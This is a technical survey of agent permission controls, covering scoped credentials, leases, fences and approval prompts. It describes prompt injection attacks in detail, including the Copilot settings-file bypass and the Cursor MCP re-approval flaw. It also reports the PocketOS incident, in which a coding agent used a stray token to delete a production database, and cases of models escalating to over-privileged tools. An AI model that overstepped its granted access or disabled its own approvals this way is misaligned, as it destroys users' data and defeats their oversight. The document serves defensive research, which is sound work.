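4. Only permission to read Confluence remains. A credential service issues a credential for it, and the agent starts work.
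5. When the task finishes or runs out of time, the runtime shuts the agent down and the credential expires.

Some services can already handle the credentials. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and operations.

The classifier chooses the permissions before the agent opens the page, so an instruction hidden in the page can't add any. But the engineer might paste a stranger's email into the request, and the classifier would then read the stranger's words as part of the task. Noyan accepts that an attacker who can influence the request may obtain any permission up to the department's ceiling, except the forbidden combinations.

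### Proving which agent is asking

The credential service must identify which agent a request concerns before it issues credentials. A permanent password is unsuitable for this because a thief could use it, like a stolen refresh token, to keep requesting new credentials.

Cloud platforms avoid this for ordinary programs by supplying a short-lived signed statement of the program's identity, which the credential service can check. The platform can identify the program because it started it. A runtime can do the same for an agent it starts. In Noyan's design, the agent has no part in the request. In a related proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, only the credential service can open a session, and it does so when the owner starts a task.

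Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a particular person or task. An agent influenced by a prompt injection passes every identity check because it is still the same agent. The credential service therefore also needs a trustworthy record of who assigned the task and what the task was.

### Predicting what a task needs

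Noyan's July 2026 paper supplied a dataset for testing this design. A language model wrote 600 office tasks for six departments, and a separate pass labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needed, out of fifteen. On a sample of 60 tasks, the labels agreed closely with an expert's (Cohen's kappa was 0.917 before any corrections, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even a ceiling based on a written policy can leave out ordinary work. The first batch included 46 cases where a task needed a permission outside its department's ceiling, and revising the company policy and the tasks together reduced these to 3.

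The evaluation, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), followed in September. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, so granting all fifteen came to 31 points per task. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of these points. The ceilings and the classifier together removed 84.4%, leaving under five points per task, of which only about half a point was unnecessary.

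The percentage of permissions removed can make a system look better than it is, because a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the combined system withheld at least one permission the task needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten permissions it grants are necessary. No version met both conditions.

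Accepting more unnecessary grants can reduce the number of blocked tasks. At one setting, the small model gave 23% of tasks a permission they didn't need and denied 21% a permission they did need. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, the figures were 42% and 11%. Coarse permissions are part of the problem. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the risk from unnecessary grants, and the system couldn't allow access to harmless records without also allowing access to sensitive ones.

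The rules against dangerous combinations of permissions added nothing while the classifier was working. Noyan then tested them as a fallback for cases where an attacker has bypassed the classifier and the agent receives every permission within its department's ceiling. The rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent needed only one permission of the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests letting the agent start with both permissions and blocking the other once it has used one, but has not tested this.

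All 600 tasks came from a single fictional company. They were also all legitimate, so the evaluation measures how much an attacker could reach, not how often an attack would succeed.

### Widening and narrowing during the task

Some of the permissions an agent needs become clear only after it has started a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

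Progent keeps a list of the tool calls the agent may make, including limits on their arguments. After each tool result, a language model can propose a new list. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new list with the old one. If the new list only removes permissions, Progent applies it immediately. If it adds any, somebody has to approve it. In the example, the permissions change as follows:

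| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the to-do list | Add reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Yes |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack posts only to that user | No |
| The injected instruction | Add sending email | Yes, and the approver can refuse |

Without approval, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if the injection affects which changes the model proposes. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with injections, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

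The solver can determine whether a change adds permissions, but not whether the user's task justifies them. In the example, the legitimate and malicious requests both come from an email, and the approver has to tell them apart. Progent can also be set to approve every addition automatically, which removes this protection. An injection can still do harm within the approved permissions. Even after the narrowing, the agent is still allowed to post any text to the user's Slack account, including a summary that the attacker has influenced.

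*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses attacks that use a permitted tool but change its arguments. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to pay $100 to a company named BillPay, and a web page tells it to pay Mallory instead. Permission to use the payment tool would cover both payments. In ToolFence, a separate model that receives only Alice's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a narrower permission in advance, for one payment of $100 to BillPay. ToolFence's monitor refuses a payment to Mallory. It also refuses a second payment to BillPay, because the permission ends after one use.

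Alice might instead ask the assistant to pay whoever is listed on a particular bill. The permission then specifies that the payee must come from that bill, so an instruction in another message can't change the payee. As with Dongol's invoice, this doesn't help if the attacker wrote the bill.

When the agent needs a step that its original permissions don't cover, it can propose the exact call, and an isolated model reviews it. If the model approves, the monitor adds a permission for the call, and the agent must propose the call again. ToolFence also stores the general form of approved permissions between sessions, which halved the number of reviews in one test. It doesn't store the payee or the amount, so approval of a payment to one account doesn't carry over to another.

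With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On AgentLAB, where an injection unfolds over a series of apparently legitimate steps, it reduced the attack success rate only from 76.3% to 29.4%. The review of extra steps is one possible weak point, because the agent that proposes a step may already have read the injection.

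### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more gradual system, elastic least privilege, in October 2026. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent may receive without a change of policy. Within that envelope the agent can request more, and each extra permission comes with a lease that expires. Each minute of holding extra permissions uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the credential service withdraws everything above the baseline. The organization's security staff also set a ceiling, which forbids certain combinations of permissions outright.

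The cost depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3 and admin permission 9. Heavier permissions also have shorter leases, of at most 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and just under 7 for administering.

The ceiling in the example follows Meta's Agents Rule of Two and forbids a session from combining all three of untrusted text, sensitive data, and the ability to send data or make changes outside the session. If φ is the share of these three properties that the session has, the multiplier is 1/(1 − φ). One property gives 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and two give 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3. The credential service refuses any request that would add the third property.

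Suppose a programmer's agent can always read the issues in two public repositories. Public issues are untrusted text, so the session has that property from the start. Before any surcharge for repeated requests, the costs are:

| Extra permissions held | Properties of the session | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Read code in a public repository | Untrusted text | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Read and write that code | Untrusted text, outside channel | (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 |
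| Read one private repository | Untrusted text, sensitive data | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Read a private repository and write to a public one | All three | Refused |

Adding permission to write also doubles the cost of the permission to read, because it brings the session closer to the forbidden combination.

To fix a failing build, the agent first reads the code for six minutes, which costs 9 units. It then requests permission to write. A surcharge for making another request so soon raises the rate from 12 to about 14 units a minute, so the next six minutes cost 84. The agent then gives up both permissions, after spending 93 units in total. If it had requested both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240.

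In another session, an issue contains injected instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository after another, and by the eighth, the surcharge has raised its total budget use to 49.3 units per minute. The budget doesn't cover a ninth. The owner receives a single request covering 22 private repositories, which looks odd for an agent assigned to summarize issues. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

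### Why the properties outlast the permissions

Fifteen minutes later, the same agent tries to publish through a pull request, a proposed change to a public repository. It no longer has permission to read private code, but the code it read earlier is still in its context. Its current permissions alone would pass a check, because they cover only untrusted text and an outside channel, which the ceiling allows. Elastic least privilege therefore keeps a record of the session's past access. Because that record still includes sensitive data, the credential service refuses the pull request. Agents that this agent starts inherit the record, and requesting a new session doesn't clear it.

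This also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving a programmer's code from a private repository to a public one. Starting a new session does not help, because the new session has to read the private code too. The owner must approve an exception, or a trusted process must prepare a clean version of the code for a separate session.

In the example, the ceiling prevented the leak. The budget only limited how much private code the agent could access and for how long. It starts full at 600 units and refills at 5 per minute, so the agent can use at most 900 units in the first hour unless the owner adds more. But an agent can leak a file in seconds. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues recommend a ban or approval at each use. They also note that an agent compromised by prompt injection could exhaust the budget to stop legitimate work.

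Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been tested experimentally. The figures above come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against treating the simulation as an empirical result.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

The proposal also relies on showing the agent how much risk each permission carries, in the hope that it will choose a less risky one. To support the need for this, Parkinson and colleagues report that across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

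The figure comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario offered six tools that could each complete the task, three of them more powerful than necessary. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. A model counted as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had an ordinary tool to try.

The rate therefore includes what models did after an error, and for at least some models this accounts for most of the rate. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The overall rates for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 were below 10%, while the rate for the small model Qwen3-8B was 64.9%.

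In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios to test whether such labels help. They showed eight models a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 for each tool, but did not enforce any restrictions. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of over-privileged tool selection fell from 38.4% to 19.1%.

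Most of that improvement was only a delay. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. With both the labels and an instruction to prefer low privilege and retry first, that share reached 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after the errors and completed only about a fifth of the tasks.

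Labels are easy to add and worth adding, but the models still escalated too often for a designer to rely on labels alone. A monitor that withholds the powerful tools prevents the models from choosing them. Nobody has yet tested the leases and the budget with real agents.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

A grant for one task limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to act. The guarantees of elastic least privilege depend on every route passing through the credential service, which Parkinson and colleagues call their most demanding assumption. That assumption failed at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in an incident that the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to April 24, 2026.

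PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his own account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains on Railway, the company that hosted its database. The agent used the token to delete the live database's storage in nine seconds. Crane had not known that the token could do this.

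Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the main points. The token was long-lived and covered the whole account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. These narrower tokens limit where an agent can act more than what it can do there. A token for the project whose domains PocketOS was managing might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

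No attacker was involved. As in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the agent met an obstacle and turned to something more powerful. Better permissions for the test task would not have prevented this, because the agent used access granted for a different task. An expiry date on the domain token or a sandbox that hid the file would probably have helped.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed Railway later recovered the data. Railway then added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, during which customers can undo them. For agents, Abdelwahab recommends a browser login in which the user selects the projects and the agent receives short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. This doesn't cancel the account-wide tokens that developers have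 already saved in their files.

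## GitHub Copilot's settings file: an agent that could restore its own permissions

In 2025, GitHub Copilot's coding agent could get past its limits by editing a file, whereas the agent at PocketOS did so with a token that somebody had left in one. Copilot is an AI programming assistant that works inside code editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In agent mode, it can edit a project's files and run terminal commands, which can do anything the user can do on the machine.

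Agent mode asked the user to confirm terminal commands, which are usually harder to undo than file edits. It wrote to files in the workspace, the folder that holds the current project, without asking. One of those files held the project's editor settings, including a setting that turned off every request for confirmation.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated the consequences in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. In outline, the attack works like this:

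1. The agent reads a source file, web page or tool result that contains a prompt injection.
2. The model follows the injection and edits the settings file. The runtime allows the edit without asking.
3. The editor applies the new setting immediately.
4. The model requests a command, and the runtime executes it without asking.

One demonstration only opened a calculator. In another, the hijacked agent downloaded malware and connected the developer's machine to a remote server that could control it. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it.

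GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that users could see each change and keep or undo it, but only after the editor had written it to disk. Some configuration takes effect as soon as its file changes, so the attack could finish before the user clicked "undo".

### Disclosure and repair

Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, later said it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in its monthly security update on August 12. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk appears to have found it independently.

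The flaw is CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry, CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 versions before 17.14.12 as affected. Visual Studio is a separate program from VS Code.

Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) announced further protections on September 11. The agent now had to ask before editing sensitive files, which by default included files outside the workspace and "dotfiles", the hidden files and folders where programs often keep their settings. Users who wanted terminal commands to run without confirmation had to opt in through the chat window, so changing a settings file was no longer enough.

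The developers also renamed the setting that turned off all confirmations and did not carry over its old value. This in effect revoked a standing permission for all users at once. Everyone who had turned the setting on, deliberately or not, had to turn it on again and click through a warning. The developers explained that people had been enabling it "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences".

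### A switch within the agent's reach

The runtime enforced Copilot's restriction on commands, so the model could not override it with persuasive text. But the agent could lift the restriction because it had access to the settings file, just as a setuid program that has temporarily dropped root can regain root through its saved user ID. An attacker didn't need to inject code, because an ordinary file edit was enough.

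A list of the agent's tools would not have revealed that it could restore its own permissions, because the risk of letting an agent edit files depends on what each file controls. Rehberger found other risky files in the workspace, including one that defines automated tasks and others that define tool servers. Developers also often use several agents on one project, so one agent could loosen the restrictions on another. Any new program that reads its configuration from the project folder can make another file risky to edit.

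Cursor's agent had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-54135. According to SecurityWeek, Cursor did not ask for approval before the agent created the file that defines its tool servers. An entry in that file can start a program, so a prompt injection could use the file to run commands.

### Which repairs are sufficient

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (November 2026) formally models the Copilot attack. Like Dongol's test for leaks, it compares the agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted text. The agent has "relative integrity" if an attacker can't make it do anything they couldn't also make the reference agent do. Copilot fails this test because the reference agent never runs the injected command. It passes the test for leaks because the command in the model only opens a calculator, which reveals nothing, so checking only for stolen data would have missed the problem.

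The obvious repair is to withdraw approval for commands once the agent has read untrusted text. This fails, because the agent may still write to the settings file, and that write grants the approval back. Blocking the write as well is still not enough if auto-approval was already on before the agent read the text. The possibilities are:

| Change to the monitor | Can the agent edit the settings? | Can an injected command run without approval? |
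|---|---|---|
| Withdraw command approval at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes, after the agent edits the settings |
| Block settings edits at the first untrusted read | No | Yes, if auto-approval was already on |
| Block settings edits and turn auto-approval off at the first untrusted read | No | No |
| Keep the settings out of the agent's reach throughout | No | No |

The last two are the repairs that the analysis proves sufficient, with computer-checked proofs. The first is a fence, which blocks even legitimate changes to the settings after the first untrusted read, as well as any command that relied on auto-approval. The second lets the agent edit ordinary files but requires the user to approve every command.

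VS Code's changes from version 1.104 correspond to the second repair, but the proof assumes that the user never approves a command. In the real editor, the agent can ask to edit the settings or run a command, and the user can say yes. The repair moved control of the switch from the agent to the user, so its strength depends on how carefully the user decides and how long each approval lasts.

### An approval that survived a change

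In Cursor, a user's approval could remain valid after somebody changed what the user had approved. Cursor reads a project file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and a command that Cursor runs on the user's machine to start the server. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reported that Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and afterwards identified it only by its name. If somebody changed the command, Cursor ran the new one every time the user opened the project, without asking for approval again.

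A malicious collaborator could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for approval and replace the command later, without needing prompt injection. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the severity at 7.2 and notes that the attacker needed write access either to the shared repository or to files on the user's machine. An agent influenced by an attacker could meet the second condition if it could freely edit the project's files.

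Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on July 16, 2025, and version 1.3 fixed it on July 29. The release notes did not mention the fix, but the team tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval request.

This ties the approval to the entry's exact text, but not to the contents of any script that the entry runs. VS Code has a similar problem with npm scripts, which are short commands that a project defines in a file named package.json. Visual Studio Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* describes a change that lets these scripts run without confirmation when terminal auto-approval is on. The developers justify the change partly by the protection against agents editing package.json. If that protection failed, an agent could add its own commands to the file and run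 them without confirmation.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too.

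Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue."

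The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each action, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, even if the 13.6% rate tripled, most of the dangerous commands would be approved.

This is a serious problem for time-limited elevation. A monitor may correctly withhold a privilege and then return it because a tired user clicked "yes". An agent under an attacker's influence can also choose when to ask, for instance after dozens of routine requests. Parkinson and colleagues add that narrow permissions lead to more requests, and that users are likely to approve broad increases just to make progress.

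Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of the plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as preferring another way to write the program. But the rejections suggest that people read a proposal when it's infrequent and requires a real choice. If so, human approval would work best for a few consequential actions that people have enough information to judge.

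### Replacing the approver

Claude Code's auto mode instead gives most of these decisions to the classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so a stranger's text can't reach it directly. That text can still influence which calls the agent proposes. If the classifier refuses three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

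The classifier also has trouble judging what users have consented to. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved, sometimes because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

### What "always allow" grants

Most coding agents let users save an answer to avoid repeated prompts. In Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, users can allow an action once, for the current session, or always. In Claude Code, how long "don't ask again" lasts depends on the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, approval of file edits ends with the session, while approval of a shell command applies to all future sessions in the same repository.

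"Always allow" turns time-limited elevation into a permanent privilege. A user who approves a command for today's task also approves it for later sessions, when the agent may read content containing an attacker's instructions. If the model follows those instructions, it can run the command for the attacker without asking the user again.

How much harm this allows depends on the rule's scope. A rule that permits one exact test command gives an attacker little, as long as nobody has changed the test, but one that permits the Python interpreter allows any program the model can write. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and rules for whole interpreters were common. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

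Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because they would bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. When the user switches to another mode, the broad rules apply again immediately, even though the context may still contain a stranger's instructions.

### The case for remembering approvals

Asking every time can also weaken security. If attention falls with each prompt, a user who has been asked about the same harmless test command fifty times is less likely to notice a dangerous command that follows. An agent that remembers the user's answer about the test command preserves attention for the dangerous one. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them all off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward doing so.

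A remembered approval can also correct a restriction that was too tight from the start. In elastic least privilege, the owner may add a permission to the agent's baseline after repeated legitimate requests for it. This is a more deliberate decision than clicking "always allow" in the middle of a task, because the owner can review how the agent has used the permission and whether it still needs it.

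The best candidates for saved approval are narrow, frequent and harmless actions, such as running a fixed set of tests. Sending mail to an arbitrary address is a poor candidate, even if Alice does it often. Some products already limit saved approvals. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. In VS Code, a saved approval to fetch pages from one web host doesn't extend to its subdomains, and users can clear all their saved approvals with one command. According to GitHub's documentation, a rule that denies an action in Copilot's command-line version overrides any saved approval.

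Saved approvals raise the same problem as the settings file, because they also have to be stored somewhere. Claude Code normally keeps them in a folder inside the project and protects that folder from unapproved edits. But the mode that skips all permission prompts also skips the prompts for editing this folder. An agent in that mode could write itself a standing approval that would still apply after the user turned the prompts back on.

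## Withdrawing an agent's tools once it reads untrusted text

Tired users approve dangerous commands, so some designers have the monitor withdraw an agent's tools automatically when the agent reads text that a stranger may have written. Operating system researchers tried similar rules long before AI agents existed, and they soon ran into the main drawback.

### The low-water mark

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described a rule for secure military computers that researchers call the low-water mark. Every process and every file has an integrity level, a rank that reflects how far people can rely on it. A process may write only to files at its own level or below. Whenever it reads a file, its own level may fall:

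new level = min(old level, level of the file)

Suppose a text editor starts at level 2 and has a level 2 report open. The user then opens a downloaded web page at level 1, and the editor drops to min(2, 1) = 1. It can no longer write to any level 2 file, so nothing in the page can get into those files through the editor. Passing the text to another program doesn't help an attacker, because any program that reads what the editor now writes also drops to level 1.

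Unfortunately, the editor can't save the report either. Researchers at Stony Brook University call this self-revocation. A program loses privileges because of something it read, and then fails in ways its programmers never prepared for. Its level can't rise again, so the user has to restart it. A stricter rule avoids this by not letting a level 2 process read the page. But somebody then has to choose the right level for each program in advance, and the rule also blocks some harmless work.

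*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2000) brought the low-water mark to Linux as a module that administrators could load into a standard kernel without changing their other software. LOMAC gave programs that read from the network a low integrity level and demoted any other process that read low-integrity data, even one running as root. If root opened a file containing a virus, the virus could not copy itself into the trusted part of the system.

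Demotion also has to deal with access the process already has. A process may still be able to use files or memory it opened before its level fell, much as a setuid program's files stay open after it drops root. FreeBSD's version of LOMAC can revoke a demoted process's access to shared memory, depending on the system's settings, according to Debian's *MAC_LOMAC(4)*. The developers of SLIM, a later Linux module, conceded in LKML (2007), the Linux kernel mailing list, that revoking access is not possible in general. SLIM revoked access in simple cases and otherwise refused the read that would have caused the demotion.

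Withdrawing tools is easier in an agent's runtime, provided that every tool call goes through the monitor, because the monitor can refuse the next call whatever the agent did before. Self-revocation is still a problem, though, because an agent can lose a tool it needs by reading untrusted text. For example, Alice's assistant reads an email and can then no longer answer it.

### A clean process for each user

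Restrictions accumulate fastest in a program that serves many people. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues addressed this problem in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (2005). Their prototype, Asbestos, kept users' data apart, while Biba's rule protected files from tampering, but restrictions accumulated in a similar way in both.

Suppose a web server process reads Alice's data, and the kernel then lets it send only to Alice. If it reads Bob's data next, it can no longer respond to anyone, because a reply to either user might contain the other's data.

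Starting a separate copy of the server for each user would solve this, but the machine would have to run thousands of processes. Asbestos instead lets one process contain many event processes, which are small isolated contexts. Each user's session gets its own event process, with its own private data and restrictions. Reading Alice's data restricts only the event process that serves Alice, and an attacker who exploits a bug there reaches only her data. This isolation uses about one and a half pages of memory per user. It still relies on some trusted code, such as the part that matches each connection to a user.

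Asbestos kept the server working by using a different context for the next user, rather than cleaning the contaminated one or lifting its restrictions. The equivalent for an email assistant is a new session for each email.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A useful agent has to let strangers influence it to some extent. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Noninterference, a classical security property, would forbid this because it requires that nothing a stranger receives depend on Alice's private data. Rules stating what the agent may reveal would solve the problem, but someone would have to write them for every task.

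Dongol's November 2026 test, relative security, avoids both problems. It compares the agent with the reference agent, which has the same job and monitor but never obeys untrusted text.

In Dongol's model, a trusted planner turns Alice's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Ordinary trusted code then carries out the plan and uses the language model for steps such as writing a summary. The model may follow instructions in any untrusted text it has read in the current session, and the attacker chooses which text it follows and at which steps. Each time it does, the agent makes one extra tool call before the plan's next step, and that call can include anything in the agent's memory. The monitor allows or refuses every call and every untrusted read.

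Suppose the stranger sends the same emails in two runs, but Alice's private data differs between them. If the stranger receives different messages, the agent has leaked something about that data. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak the difference between those two sets of data, possibly in reply to a different email.

The calendar assistant passes this test because a stranger who injects "send your calendar" learns nothing they couldn't learn by sending a genuine meeting request. If the assistant also has access to a password reset code, it fails, because an injection can make it send the code. The reference agent never sends the code, whatever the email says.

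The test is sometimes too weak. For example, an assistant might tell any stranger whether their guess at Alice's four-digit PIN is right. For any two PINs, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent can leak the difference. An injection that makes the assistant send the whole PIN therefore passes the test, even though it saves the stranger thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter test that catches this injection by requiring the reference agent's emails to be chosen without knowledge of the secret.

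### The fence theorem

Dongol's main result is that a fence at the first untrusted read makes the agent relatively secure for every plan, regardless of what text the model follows or when, as long as no later trusted input restores any of the withdrawn tools. The agent also passes the stricter test.

The proof follows the two agents side by side:

1. Before the first untrusted read, the model's context contains nothing to obey, so both agents take the same steps.
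2. At that read, the monitor withdraws the tools before the text enters the context.
3. If the model later obeys an injection, the monitor refuses the call and nothing else changes. The reference agent simply waits.
4. Both agents then take the plan's next step, with the monitor in the same state, so the stranger receives the same messages from both.

Dongol checked the proof by computer. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call, that the attacker fixes in advance when the model will obey, and that refused calls have no effect the attacker can see. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* extends the theorem from leaks to unwanted actions, such as payments the user never requested.

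Relative security comes from research on processors that execute some instructions early, based on a guess about what the program will do next. In that setting, a fence just before the leaking instruction is enough. An agent needs the fence earlier, as soon as it reads untrusted text, because an injection adds its own leaking call and the model may make that call at any point afterward.

Dongol tests three positions, which look like this for an assistant that reads a stranger's email and looks up Alice's account number:

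| Position | Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read email, look up number, withdraw sending | The account number and anything else in memory |
| Middle | Read email, withdraw sending, look up number | Whatever was in memory at the start |
| Early | Withdraw sending, read email, look up number | Nothing |

The middle position keeps the assistant from sending the account number. But its memory may already contain private data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data as soon as it has read the email. Only the early position prevents both leaks.

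The first untrusted read can also come sooner than a developer expects. In an attack called tool poisoning, a malicious tool server hides an instruction in the description of one of its tools. The runtime loads these descriptions when the session starts, so it has to withdraw tools before Alice types anything. Withdrawing only the malicious server's tools isn't enough, because the hidden instruction can cause the model to misuse a mail tool from a trusted server.

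### Giving the tools back

An assistant that runs for weeks needs its withdrawn tools back. Dongol considers an assistant that repeatedly reads a confidential daily report, posts it to Alice's private workspace, and then reads an email and shows it to her. Reading the email disables the assistant's tools for posting and sending.

In one version, the arrival of the next report switches both tools back on. In the other, the runtime starts a new session each day, and the new session switches them on. The table shows what the model has in its context, and whether it can send:

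| Event | One continuing session | A new session each day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's report arrives | No email, sending on | No email, sending on |
| The assistant reads a stranger's email | Monday's email, sending off | Monday's email, sending off |
| Tuesday's report arrives | Monday's email, sending on | No email, sending on |

In the continuing session, the model can follow the instructions in Monday's email on Tuesday and send that day's report to the stranger. The report is trustworthy, but the email is still in the context. Alice's assistant makes the same mistake when its privileges are dropped only temporarily, because it regains the ability to send in order to reply to Bob.

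The daily sessions are secure because the assistant never has the email and the sending tool at the same time. For jobs that never end, Dongol's proof also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injections. Otherwise it might keep making refused calls and never reach the next day's session. Each new session must also clear everything the model retains from untrusted text, and some agents reload stored notes that would bring the injected instruction back.

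### Approving a tool or an exact message

The assistant can reply to an email it has just read if Alice approves. If her approval covers any message, an injected call can use it up, as can happen with time-limited elevation. If she instead approves the exact message, the monitor refuses everything else.

Dongol proves that exact approval works against every injection that tries to send mail, again provided the model doesn't obey the injection forever. The stranger receives the replies Alice approved and nothing else. Exact approval also delivers the honest replies, which a fence does not.

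The guarantee fails if the stranger can measure timing precisely. Suppose the injected instruction is to send the account number, and the reply Alice has approved is that same number. The monitor allows the injected call, so the reply goes out one step earlier than planned. The stranger learns from the timing that the approved reply matches the account number.

Such a coincidence is unlikely, but an attacker can create a more useful signal deliberately. The attacker could inject an instruction to send the approved reply immediately if the account number starts with 4, and to wait otherwise. The timing of each reply would then reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about Alice's data. In a real mail system, ordinary delays would probably hide most of such a small difference.

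*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for agent memory that is not yet built, combines exact approval with a version of Biba's rule. A user could give the agent standing permission, for example to pay the rent every month, and the agent could use it without asking as long as its context contained no untrusted text. Once untrusted text entered the context, the user would have to approve the exact payment. Users would therefore see fewer prompts, and most of them would come in sessions where an injection is possible.

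### What a fence costs

Withdrawing an agent's tools once it reads untrusted text can block the user's own task along with an attack. In a banking task from AgentDojo, the user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* points out that blocking payments stops the theft but also prevents the agent from paying the bill.

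Other tasks have the same problem. A fence would have stopped the attack in which a public GitHub issue made an agent publish private data, because the agent could not have proposed a change after reading the issue. But the user had asked the agent to look at the open issues, and dealing with them may require proposing a change. A fence on loading images, used against EchoLeak, would also remove images from legitimate answers.

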